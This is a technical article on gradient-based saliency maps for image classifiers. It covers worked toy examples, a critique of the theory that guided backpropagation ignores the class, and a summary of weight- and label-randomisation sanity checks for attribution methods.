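# Odd behaviours of gradient-based saliency maps and guided backpropagation: theories, counterexamples and remedies

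## How a backward pass becomes a picture

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a picture that scores each pixel of an image for its part in one output of a neural network. Engineers use these maps to check image classifiers, whose millions of weights nobody can interpret directly. When a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the map should show which pixels contributed to that label. The best-known methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels, and display the resulting values as an image. These methods need little computation, with some using a single backward pass and others a few hundred at most.

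The simplest saliency maps tend to look noisy, some of the cleanest hardly change when computed for a different class, and some change even though the prediction stays the same. Whether any of these behaviours is a defect depends on how the map is computed and what its designers meant it to show.

### A classifier with three pixels

Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. A ReLU, the function max(0, t), then sets negative sums to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. After several rounds of this, a final layer computes one weighted sum per class, a raw score called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

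Lecture slides from the University of Toronto trace a backward pass through a network with three input pixels, one two-weight filter, a ReLU and a maximum. Adding a second filter and an output logit turns this network into a classifier small enough to check by hand.

Let the pixels be (3, 1, 2). Filter A has the weights (1, −1) and filter B has (−1, 2). Each filter is applied to the left pair of pixels and to the right pair. Filter A gives 3 − 1 = 2 on the left and 1 − 2 = −1 on the right. The ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and pooling keeps the 2. Filter B gives −1 and 3, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 3, and pooling keeps the 3. Let the logit for "cat" be twice A's value minus B's value, which is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.

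The backward pass starts at the final layer, which sends its weights down as signals, 2 to filter A and −1 to filter B. Pooling passes each signal to the position that had the larger activation and sends zero to the other. The ReLU then passes a signal wherever the unit was active in the forward pass, as both of these units were. Each filter multiplies its signal by its own weights and adds the results to the pixels it covered. Filter A adds 2 and −2 to the left pair of pixels, and filter B adds 1 and −2 to the right pair. The total is (2, −1, −2), one number per pixel.

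This is the plain gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. If the left pixel rises by a tiny amount, the "cat" logit rises by twice that amount.

### Three rules for one ReLU

Everything in that backward pass follows from the chain rule of calculus. Two famous methods break the chain rule at a single point, the ReLU. Write *y* for the value that entered the ReLU on the way up, *R* for the signal that comes back from above, and *T* for the signal that goes on down. In a notation close to that of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, the rules are:

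- plain gradient: *T* = *R* if *y* > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: *T* = *R* if *R* > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: *T* = *R* if *y* > 0 and *R* > 0, otherwise 0

One unit and four sign combinations show all the differences there are.

| Value entering the ReLU (*y*) | Signal from above (*R*) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
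| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three-pixel network, both modified rules set the signal of −1 to zero at the ReLU on its way back to filter B. Only filter A's share reaches the pixels, so the map becomes (2, −2, 0). The right pixel, which lowers the "cat" logit, no longer shows up in the map. The final map can still contain negative numbers because filters have negative weights. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give the same map here because pooling sent signals only to active units, but they differ when a positive signal reaches an inactive unit.

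Later descriptions sometimes misstate these rules. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write that DeconvNet passes a signal only through ReLUs that were on, but the original method does not check this. A review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describes guided backpropagation as removing entries that are negative in both passes, when it removes entries that are negative in either one.

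These methods were designed for different purposes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, a further assumption that the Taylor expansion does not guarantee, and they used the maps to locate objects in images.

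In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked what input pattern had caused a given unit in the middle of the network to fire. Their DeconvNet keeps one activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero and works downwards, repeating the same steps at every layer. It returns each value to the position of the maximum in its pooling region, which the forward pass stored as a "switch", then applies a ReLU to the signal, and then applies the flipped filter. They included the ReLU because the network's feature maps are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this procedure differs from an ordinary gradient only in the ReLU step.

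Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* after building a network without max-pooling, which left DeconvNet with no switches to use. To picture what the higher layers had learned, they combined the other two rules. The forward activations tie the picture to the image at hand, and the ban on negative signals removes units that lower the activation under study. They acknowledged that the result was not the true gradient, calling it an "imputed" version.

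Neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation began as an explanation of why a network chose one class over another, which partly answers the complaint that they ignore the class. But Zeiler and Fergus claimed that their reconstructions implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, and Springenberg and colleagues also drew pictures for the layer just below the softmax.

### The other methods in one line each

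Here $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class *c* at input *x*. The last column of the table shows each method's map for the three-pixel "cat".

| Method | Formula | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$ | (6, −1, −4) |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$ | (6, −1, −4) |
| SmoothGrad | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+g_k)$, with $g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | (2, −1, −2) |
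| Grad-CAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\right)$, with $\omega_k$ the average of $\partial S_c/\partial A_k$ over positions | (2, 0) |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $r_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j$ | (6, −1, −4) |
| LRP, z-plus rule | $r_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'}^{+}}\,r_j$ | (1, 0, 0) |

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. The baseline for images is usually black, here (0, 0, 0). The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it so that the scores add up to the logit at the image minus the logit at the baseline, a property they call completeness. In the example, the scores add up to 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which equals the difference between the two logits.

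SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to *n* copies of the image and averages their maps $M_c$. In the example, it returns the plain gradient if the noise is too small to switch any ReLU on or off.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It weights each filter's activation map $A_k$ by the average gradient over that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarser than the image (here, two positions for three pixels), so software stretches it to the image's size. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to restore detail.

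Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as "relevance" and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Unit *i* sends $z_{ji}$, its activation times the connecting weight, to unit *j*, and $z_j$ is the sum of everything *j* receives, including the bias. The epsilon rule gives unit *i* a fraction of *j*'s relevance $r_j$ equal to its share of $z_j$; the small $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions, so a single pixel receives all the relevance in the example. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups LRP with the three ReLU rules because the methods differ mainly in how they carry values back through ReLU and convolutional layers.

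The table's maps for gradient times input, the epsilon rule and Integrated Gradients are identical. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the first two are equal in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Integrated Gradients matches them here because the toy network has no biases, so the gradient stays constant from black to the image. In a real network, the gradient would generally vary along that path.

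### Sensitivity, contribution and evidence

People use saliency maps to answer at least three questions, often without noticing that they differ: what the output is sensitive to, what contributed to the score, and where in the data the evidence for the class lies.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into x₂. But if the investor started with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then x₁ supplied $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, since x₂ ranks first by sensitivity and x₁ by contribution. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP aim to measure contribution.

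Sensitivity and contribution are also different from evidence. Suppose glare adds the same random brightness to an object pixel and a background pixel, and only the object pixel contains any signal from the object. A good classifier subtracts the background pixel to cancel the glare. Its logit is then sensitive to the background pixel, and that pixel contributes to the score, but on its own the pixel holds no information about the class. The formulas above don't include the data distribution, so they can't reliably distinguish such a pixel from one that carries evidence.

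A pixel's contribution can only be defined relative to a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where multiplying the gradient by the image never highlights the ball. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report these assumptions, including the baseline, the path from it and the quantity that a backward rule conserves.

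Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network computes, whether or not the map looks plausible. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier highlights the snow, and a viewer who expected it to highlight the animal may well think the map is wrong. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their own expectations over methods that follow the network more closely. There is usually no correct map to compare against, so it is hard to tell whether a strange picture comes from a strange network or a bad method.

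### Comparing two maps

For this reason, many tests of saliency maps change something, such as the class or the weights, and measure how much the map changes, rather than checking whether the map is right. The result depends on how that change is measured.

Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) computes it both with the signs and after taking absolute values. The choice can reverse the result. For example, flipping every sign in the map (6, −1, −4) gives (−6, 1, 4), and the correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs but 1 with absolute values.

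Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the Euclidean norms of both lists, giving $a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$. The result depends on the signs of the entries but not on the overall scale of either map. Cosine similarity can also compare a map with the image itself, which is called input alignment. For the plain gradient (2, −1, −2) and the pixels (3, 1, 2), the input alignment is about 0.09, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

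The structural similarity index, SSIM, is closer to a comparison by eye. It moves a small window over both pictures and compares average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. With means μ, variances σ², covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ and two small constants that keep the fraction stable, the score in each window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

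Two maps with the same outlines can score high on SSIM even if their pixel rankings differ in detail.

Researchers usually process the gradients before comparing them, and each step discards information. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and keep only the largest of the three colour channels. A pixel that counts for the class then looks the same as one that counts against it, which is why Ancona and colleagues left such maps out of their comparison. Discarding the sign can still be reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign, so in photographs the sign may depend more on lighting than on the class. The sign does carry meaning for white digits on a black background.

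Rescaling also removes the absolute size of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues normalise their maps to the range from −1 to 1, and concede that this hides properties such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients. They think it doesn't affect how people perceive the picture. That is probably true, but if every score in a map shrank a thousandfold, the rescaled map would be exactly the same.

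## Guided backpropagation draws nearly the same picture for every class

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Nie and colleagues gave it a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the highest logit and for others chosen at random, such as number 482. The plain gradients were noisy and changed greatly from logit to logit. Guided backpropagation produced a clean picture of the cat with part of the background gone, and DeconvNet produced a similar picture with a texture over it. Neither picture changed much with the logit, so the maps for logit 482 still showed the cat.

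Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already found this problem. They described each method as a network run in reverse. It takes two inputs, a signal at the top that selects the unit to explain and a record of which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each pooling window during the forward pass. On AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, they kept the record fixed and changed the signal from the most active unit to a random one, and then to a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the signal started in the deepest layers.

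In their AlexNet experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient also looks nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues cite the same work for the observation that the plain gradient is very sensitive to the class, which doesn't match that result. The two findings may still be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues also measured distances pixel by pixel. The gradient can stay over the same object while its individual pixels change in value and sign, and pixel-by-pixel distances pick up those changes.

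The ReLU rule affected the pictures much more than the choice of unit did. Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight reversed networks, with and without each of the pooling switches, the forward ReLU masks and an extra ReLU on the backward signal. Object edges appeared only with the backward ReLU. The masks made the result sharper, and the switches improved it slightly. The switches and masks record the positions and signs of the activations but not their strengths. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. If the strengths of the waves are randomised but their phases are kept, the image's edges survive.

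### Two pixels and eight filters

A two-pixel patch can show how the backward ReLU removes information about the class. Let the patch be the unit vector at 22.5 degrees, (0.92, 0.38), and let eight filters of length 1 point in directions 45 degrees apart. A filter is active when its angle to the patch is less than 90 degrees, so the filters at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees are active. Class A's output weights alternate between +1 and −1 around the circle, starting with +1 for the filter at −45 degrees. Class B has the opposite weights.

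The plain gradient for class A adds up the active filters with their signs:

$$(0.71,-0.71)-(1,0)+(0.71,0.71)-(0,1)=(0.41,-1).$$

This vector is perpendicular to the patch. In a network without biases, the logit is the dot product of the gradient and the input, so here the positive and negative contributions cancel and the logit is zero.

Guided backpropagation drops the two filters with negative output weights. The filters at −45 and 45 degrees remain, and their sum, (1.41, 0), has a cosine of 0.92 with the patch. For class B the plain gradient reverses, but guided backpropagation now keeps the filters at 0 and 90 degrees. Their sum, (1, 1), also has a cosine of 0.92 with the patch.

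| | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0.41, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Class B | (−0.41, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Cosine with the patch | 0 for both | 0.92 for both | undefined |

In a network without biases, a filter is active only when its dot product with the patch is positive. A sum of active filters with positive weights therefore also has a positive dot product with the patch, while a sum with mixed signs can have a positive or negative one. So if such a network has one hidden layer, the cosine between the guided map and the input is never negative, whether the weights are trained or random.

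The guided maps for the two classes are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because each class keeps only two filters. If the filters are instead spaced every 15 degrees, with weights still alternating, twelve are active and each class keeps six. The guided maps then lie 7.5 degrees on either side of the patch and the cosine between them rises to 0.97, while the plain gradients still point in opposite directions.

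DeconvNet's output is zero here. For class A, it also keeps the inactive filters at 135 and 225 degrees, which exactly cancel those at −45 and 45 degrees.

### The proof for random weights

Nie and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Theorem 1. In a random network with enough filters, the guided map for any logit is approximately the input image. They call the network "three-layer" because they count the input. It has one convolutional layer with *N* filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Write $y_j$ for the *j*-th patch of the image $x$, $w_i$ for the *i*-th filter, which has *p* weights, and $V_{ij}$ for the output weight that connects filter *i* at patch *j* to the chosen class. The logit is

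$$S(x)=\sum_i\sum_j V_{ij}\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot y_j).$$

Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $c^2$.

On the way back, filter *i* at patch *j* receives the signal $V_{ij}$, so under the guided rule patch *j* receives

$$\theta_j=\sum_i \max(0,V_{ij})\;w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0],$$

where the last factor is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. When *N* is large, the average of these terms is close to the expected value of one of them. The output weight $V_{ij}$ is independent of the filter $w_i$, so this expected value splits into a product:

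$$\frac{\theta_j}{N}\approx\mathbb{E}[\max(0,V)]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y_j>0]\big].$$

Half of the output weights are negative and count as zero. The rest are positive, so the mean of the rectified weights is positive, at $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ or about $0.40c$. This mean is the same for every class, even though each logit has different output weights.

The mean of the active filters follows from symmetry. A Gaussian filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so one can rotate the axes until one of them lies along the patch. Being active only requires the filter's component along that axis to be positive. In every other direction, positive and negative values remain equally likely and average out to zero. Along the patch the mean is again $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives

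$$\theta_j\approx N\,\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

Each patch thus receives a signal that points in the same direction as the patch. The last step is to put the patches back in their places and add them where they overlap.

### From patches to the image

The formula divides each patch by its own length. After the patches return to their places, a pixel $x_t$ ends up as

$$x_t\cdot\sum_{j\,\text{covering}\,t}\frac{1}{\lVert y_j\rVert},$$

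up to a constant. This is the original image only if the sum is the same for every pixel. Nie and colleagues get there by assuming that all patches have the same length and by ignoring the border of the image, where fewer patches cover each pixel. They introduce the assumption with the word "ideally".

Photographs don't satisfy this condition, since a patch of bright sky is a much longer vector than a patch in shadow. For example, if two patches that don't overlap have pixel values (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), the formula gives (0.6, 0.8) for both, which removes the tenfold difference in brightness. For a real photograph, the result is the image with its local contrast evened out, so that detail in dark areas stands out as much as detail in bright ones. The photograph is still recognisable and the formula still doesn't depend on the class, so the main conclusion holds.

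The published text has been corrected. Its acknowledgements thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of Theorem 1 but don't describe the error. Sixt later studied a wider set of methods with Granz and Landgraf. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that their results for guided backpropagation agree with the theory.

The theorem also requires "enough" filters, and larger filters require more of them. The mean of the active filters has a length of 0.40*c* whatever their size, but the random deviations around it add up over all *p* weights. Nie and colleagues take from the statistical literature an upper bound on the number of filters needed, which grows like $p/\epsilon^2$ for an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring some slower-growing factors. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. For an error below 0.1, the formula gives 2,700 filters,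 and the paper puts the requirement on the order of a thousand. A unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input. For 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, it has 150,528 weights, and the same formula gives 15 million units. Small filters are therefore the other main cause of the clean pictures, alongside the backward ReLU.

### Why DeconvNet needs max-pooling

The guided map survives averaging because both factors in the product have a mean other than zero. The plain gradient leaves the output weights unrectified, so their mean is zero. DeconvNet rectifies the output weights but includes the inactive filters, and the mean of all filters is zero. In both cases the map is a sum of many random terms that average to nothing, and by the central limit theorem such a sum looks like Gaussian noise. This is Theorem 2. (The published proof gives the mean square of a rectified weight as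 $c^2$ when it is half that, but rescaling the map removes the constant.)

Nie and colleagues conclude that neither map preserves any information about the input, which is true of the average over all random networks. For a particular network, the plain gradient is still the exact derivative of the logit, and it looks like noise because the function is random.

Max-pooling explains why DeconvNet gives a recognisable cat on VGG-16 when, by this account, it should not work. An inactive unit has the value zero, so it can be the maximum of a pooling window only if the whole window is inactive. DeconvNet sends the signal back to the stored position of the maximum, which is therefore usually an active unit. These stored positions, called pooling switches, act much like the forward ReLU mask, so DeconvNet approximates guided backpropagation.

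Nie and colleagues assume in their derivation that a unit wins if and only if it is active, which is too strong. Suppose a window holds four units, each active half the time and independent of the others. Two are active on average, but only one can win. Leaving out the other active unit does little harm, because the winner's filter still has a positive dot product with its patch. The one window in sixteen where all four units are inactive does more harm, because the signal then goes to a filter whose dot product with its patch is negative. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of mismatch goes away as filters are added, unlike the error in guided backpropagation, and suggest that this may cause the texture in DeconvNet's pictures.

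Zeiler and Fergus included the switches to preserve the image's structure, and *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) describes them as crucial for DeconvNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi found them much less important for the guided rule, which produced a recognisable picture even without them. That fits the theory, because guided backpropagation already has the ReLU masks. Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much of the image the record contains, by training separate networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output plus parts of the record. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches reduced it by a further 15%.

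### Deeper networks and trained weights

Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper random networks. They argue that the signal reaching the first layer's ReLUs still behaves like independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. If so, the analysis of one layer still applies. To show this, they ignore the effect of any single weight on whether its unit is active.

But Theorem 1 depends on that influence. Each weight of an active filter tends slightly towards the value of its pixel, and these small tendencies add up to produce the image. The same reasoning applied to a higher layer implies that the backward signal tends towards the activations of the layer below, so strongly active units receive more of it. Strongly active filters also match their patches best, so the neglected effect should improve the recovered image. The conclusion would then still hold, but for a different reason from the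 one given in the proof.

The theory is only a sketch for trained weights, which are not independent Gaussian draws. Nie and colleagues point out that trained filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch without edges may activate none of them and drop out of the map. Higher layers remove further patches in the same way. In the two-pixel example, a patch would drop out if it pointed to the right and all the filters pointed to the left.

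To explain why the class still doesn't matter, they plot histograms of the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16. Both histograms are narrow, nearly identical Gaussians, from which they infer that the guided maps of any two units in the layer are almost the same. The map for any logit is then a positive mixture of nearly identical pictures, so choosing a different logit hardly changes the map.

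The histograms alone can't support that inference. Shuffling a unit's weights leaves the histogram unchanged but connects the unit to different features. The plain gradient also uses these weights, and its maps do change with the class. The histograms do suggest that the weights resemble random draws, in which case the averaging in Theorem 1 would make the guided maps alike. Experiments are needed to test whether the resemblance is close enough.

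### The experiments

The first set of tests used random weights, for which the theory's predictions are clearest. In a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet gave noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. Adding a max-pooling layer to the convolutional network made DeconvNet's picture recognisable and did not change the other two. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph, a more complete picture than the trained network gave.

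Nie and colleagues then varied the number of filters and hidden units. Larger networks of both kinds produced better pictures, but a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. They say this confirms that small filters matter.

This comparison is not well controlled, because the fully connected network received an image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels to save computation. That left 12,288 input values, with about 5.7 hidden units for each. The convolutional network had 64 filters of 147 weights, or 0.4 filters per weight. By the formula $p/\epsilon^2$, the fully connected network should have produced the less noisy picture. However, the formula applies to one patch at a time, and in the convolutional network about twelve overlapping patches cover each pixel, each with its own output weights. Averaging over them removes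 more of the noise, so by a rough count the two networks should be about equally noisy. The rest of the visible difference may come from the convolutional network's larger image, in which the eye can smooth over more pixels. The earlier test with 4,096 units is better evidence because both networks received the full-size image.

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, computed maps for two random logits per image, and averaged the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. In the trained network it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. This is the strongest evidence that these two methods are insensitive to the class, because it comes from thousands of images instead of a few examples.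 It is weaker evidence in favour of the plain gradient, whose maps are also far apart in the random VGG-16, which hasn't been trained to recognise any class. A large distance therefore shows that a map depends on the logit, but not that it marks the right pixels.

Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial example, an image with a small change designed to fool the network. They altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the network's error. VGG-16 then classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

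A map that explains the decision should change when the decision does, so the result is evidence against the two modified methods. It is weaker evidence about the plain gradient, because the experiment has no control. An equally small change to the image that left the label at "panda" would have shown whether the plain gradient was responding to the new class or only to the new pixels.

The most informative experiment mixed trained and random weights in VGG-16. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later ones random. As they added trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more and more of the background. Once the last group of convolutional layers had its trained weights, the picture was nearly final, and it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Those layers produce the logits, so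 a map that ignores them can't explain why one logit is higher than another. (Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison into a general test, the parameter randomisation test.)

They also did the reverse, randomising one layer of an otherwise trained network. The picture was blurry when the first layer was random, sharp but full of background when a middle layer was random, and sharp and free of background when a layer near the end of the convolutional part was random. The early layers therefore have the largest effect on the picture. Nie and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on ResNet-50, a deeper network in which some connections skip layers, and found much the same behaviour with an added grid-like texture. They suspect the skip connections cause the texture but leave the question open.

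### Unrelated to the decision?

The experiments support the claim that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly depend on which logit one chooses to explain. But the maps do depend on what the network has learned, since trained and random versions of VGG-16 give different pictures, and the background disappears as trained layers replace random ones. Nie and colleagues therefore go further than the experiments allow when they conclude that both methods perform a partial recovery of the image that is "unrelated to the network decisions".

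The background disappears because trained convolutional layers respond to some patterns and not others, and every later computation depends on what they pass on. If no filter in the first layer responds to a patch, a slight change to that patch can't affect any logit. This filtering is part of how the network reaches its decision, even though all the classes share it. Nie and colleagues' own comparison of guided maps with a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, shows this filtering. The results look very similar, but the guided maps leave out parts of the background that the edge detector keeps.

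Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how well the maps locate an object by using them as a starting point for GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. They tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known outlines. The score is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. With maps from AlexNet, guided backpropagation scored 55.6% and the plain gradient 57.1%, close to the 57.3% of a specialised method trained on much more detailed data. A fixed blob unrelated to the image scored 46.3%, and DeconvNet scored only slightly higher, at 48.3%.

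AlexNet had learned fewer than half of the object categories in that test. Its guided maps still found the objects, which suggests that the maps reflect a general ability to tell objects from background. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that the information in the map comes from the forward pass, so the map emphasises whatever object the network has detected, regardless of which unit is selected at the top. They attribute DeconvNet's poor score to its lack of ReLU masks. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which Nie and colleagues group together as image recovery, therefore differ considerably in how well they pick out an object.

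The claim that guided backpropagation "recovers" the image is better supported for random networks than for trained ones. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between maps for different classes but not the distance between a map and the image, and a map can ignore the class without resembling the input. For trained networks, they base their claim that the map is a filtered copy of the image on how the pictures look and on the histogram argument. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats the resemblance to the input as a quantity to explain, and extends the theory to several other methods.

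A bright region in a guided map means that the convolutional layers respond to something there, which may count for the class in question, against it, or neither. A blank region may mean that the filters did not respond to it, or that guided backpropagation discarded a negative signal during the backward pass, as it did with the right-hand pixel of the three-pixel "cat".

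## Maps that survive when the network's weights are randomised

Replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers destroys its ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change as well. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea and applied them to a range of saliency methods. They argued that a method whose maps don't change can't help people debug a network or find out what it has learned, however convincing the maps look.

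### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomisation test compares the maps of a trained network with those of the same network after random numbers have replaced some or all of its weights. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layer that produces the logits, computes the map, randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

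Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions included the correct class 93.9% of the time. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, one block of filters at a time. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

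They compared maps using four measures: Spearman rank correlation with signs, the same correlation without signs, SSIM, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.002 of zero.

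In the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new ones it did no better than guessing. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. Their motivating example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map looks the same whether the network was trained on these or on the correct diagnoses, it can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

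| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the input remains | Signs change, digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes until the early layers are random | Map changes but still marks most of the digit as positive |

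By this account the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation failed. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, because it takes its fine detail from the guided backpropagation map. The paper sets no numerical threshold for passing, and the measures don't always agree. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM scored near the top of the SSIM scale, like the two methods that failed, probably because it stretches a very coarse map to the size of the photograph. The SSIM windows were only five pixels wide, so most contained an almost uniform patch in both maps, and two uniform patches count as having the same pattern.

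Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map that depends only on the network's architecture may still be informative, since even untrained convolutional networks can help remove noise from a picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the tasks used in the randomisation experiments confound the comparison.

### An outline that shows through random gradients

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps look much the same after the weights are randomised, even though their signs change, because both methods multiply gradients by the image. Suppose a 28 × 28 picture of a digit has 150 equally bright pixels and 634 black ones with the value zero. If random numbers replace the gradient, every black pixel scores exactly zero and every bright pixel gets a random score. In absolute values, the map is a speckled digit on an empty background. A different random gradient changes the speckles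 but gives the same digit.

The rank correlation between two such maps can be worked out. If a fraction *p* of the pixels is bright, the expected correlation of the absolute values is approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p^2/3}.$$

If two maps share only the input image, and 150 of its 784 pixels are bright, the expected rank correlation between the maps' absolute values is 0.985. If the signs are kept, the expected correlation is zero, because a bright pixel is equally likely to have the same sign in both maps or opposite signs.

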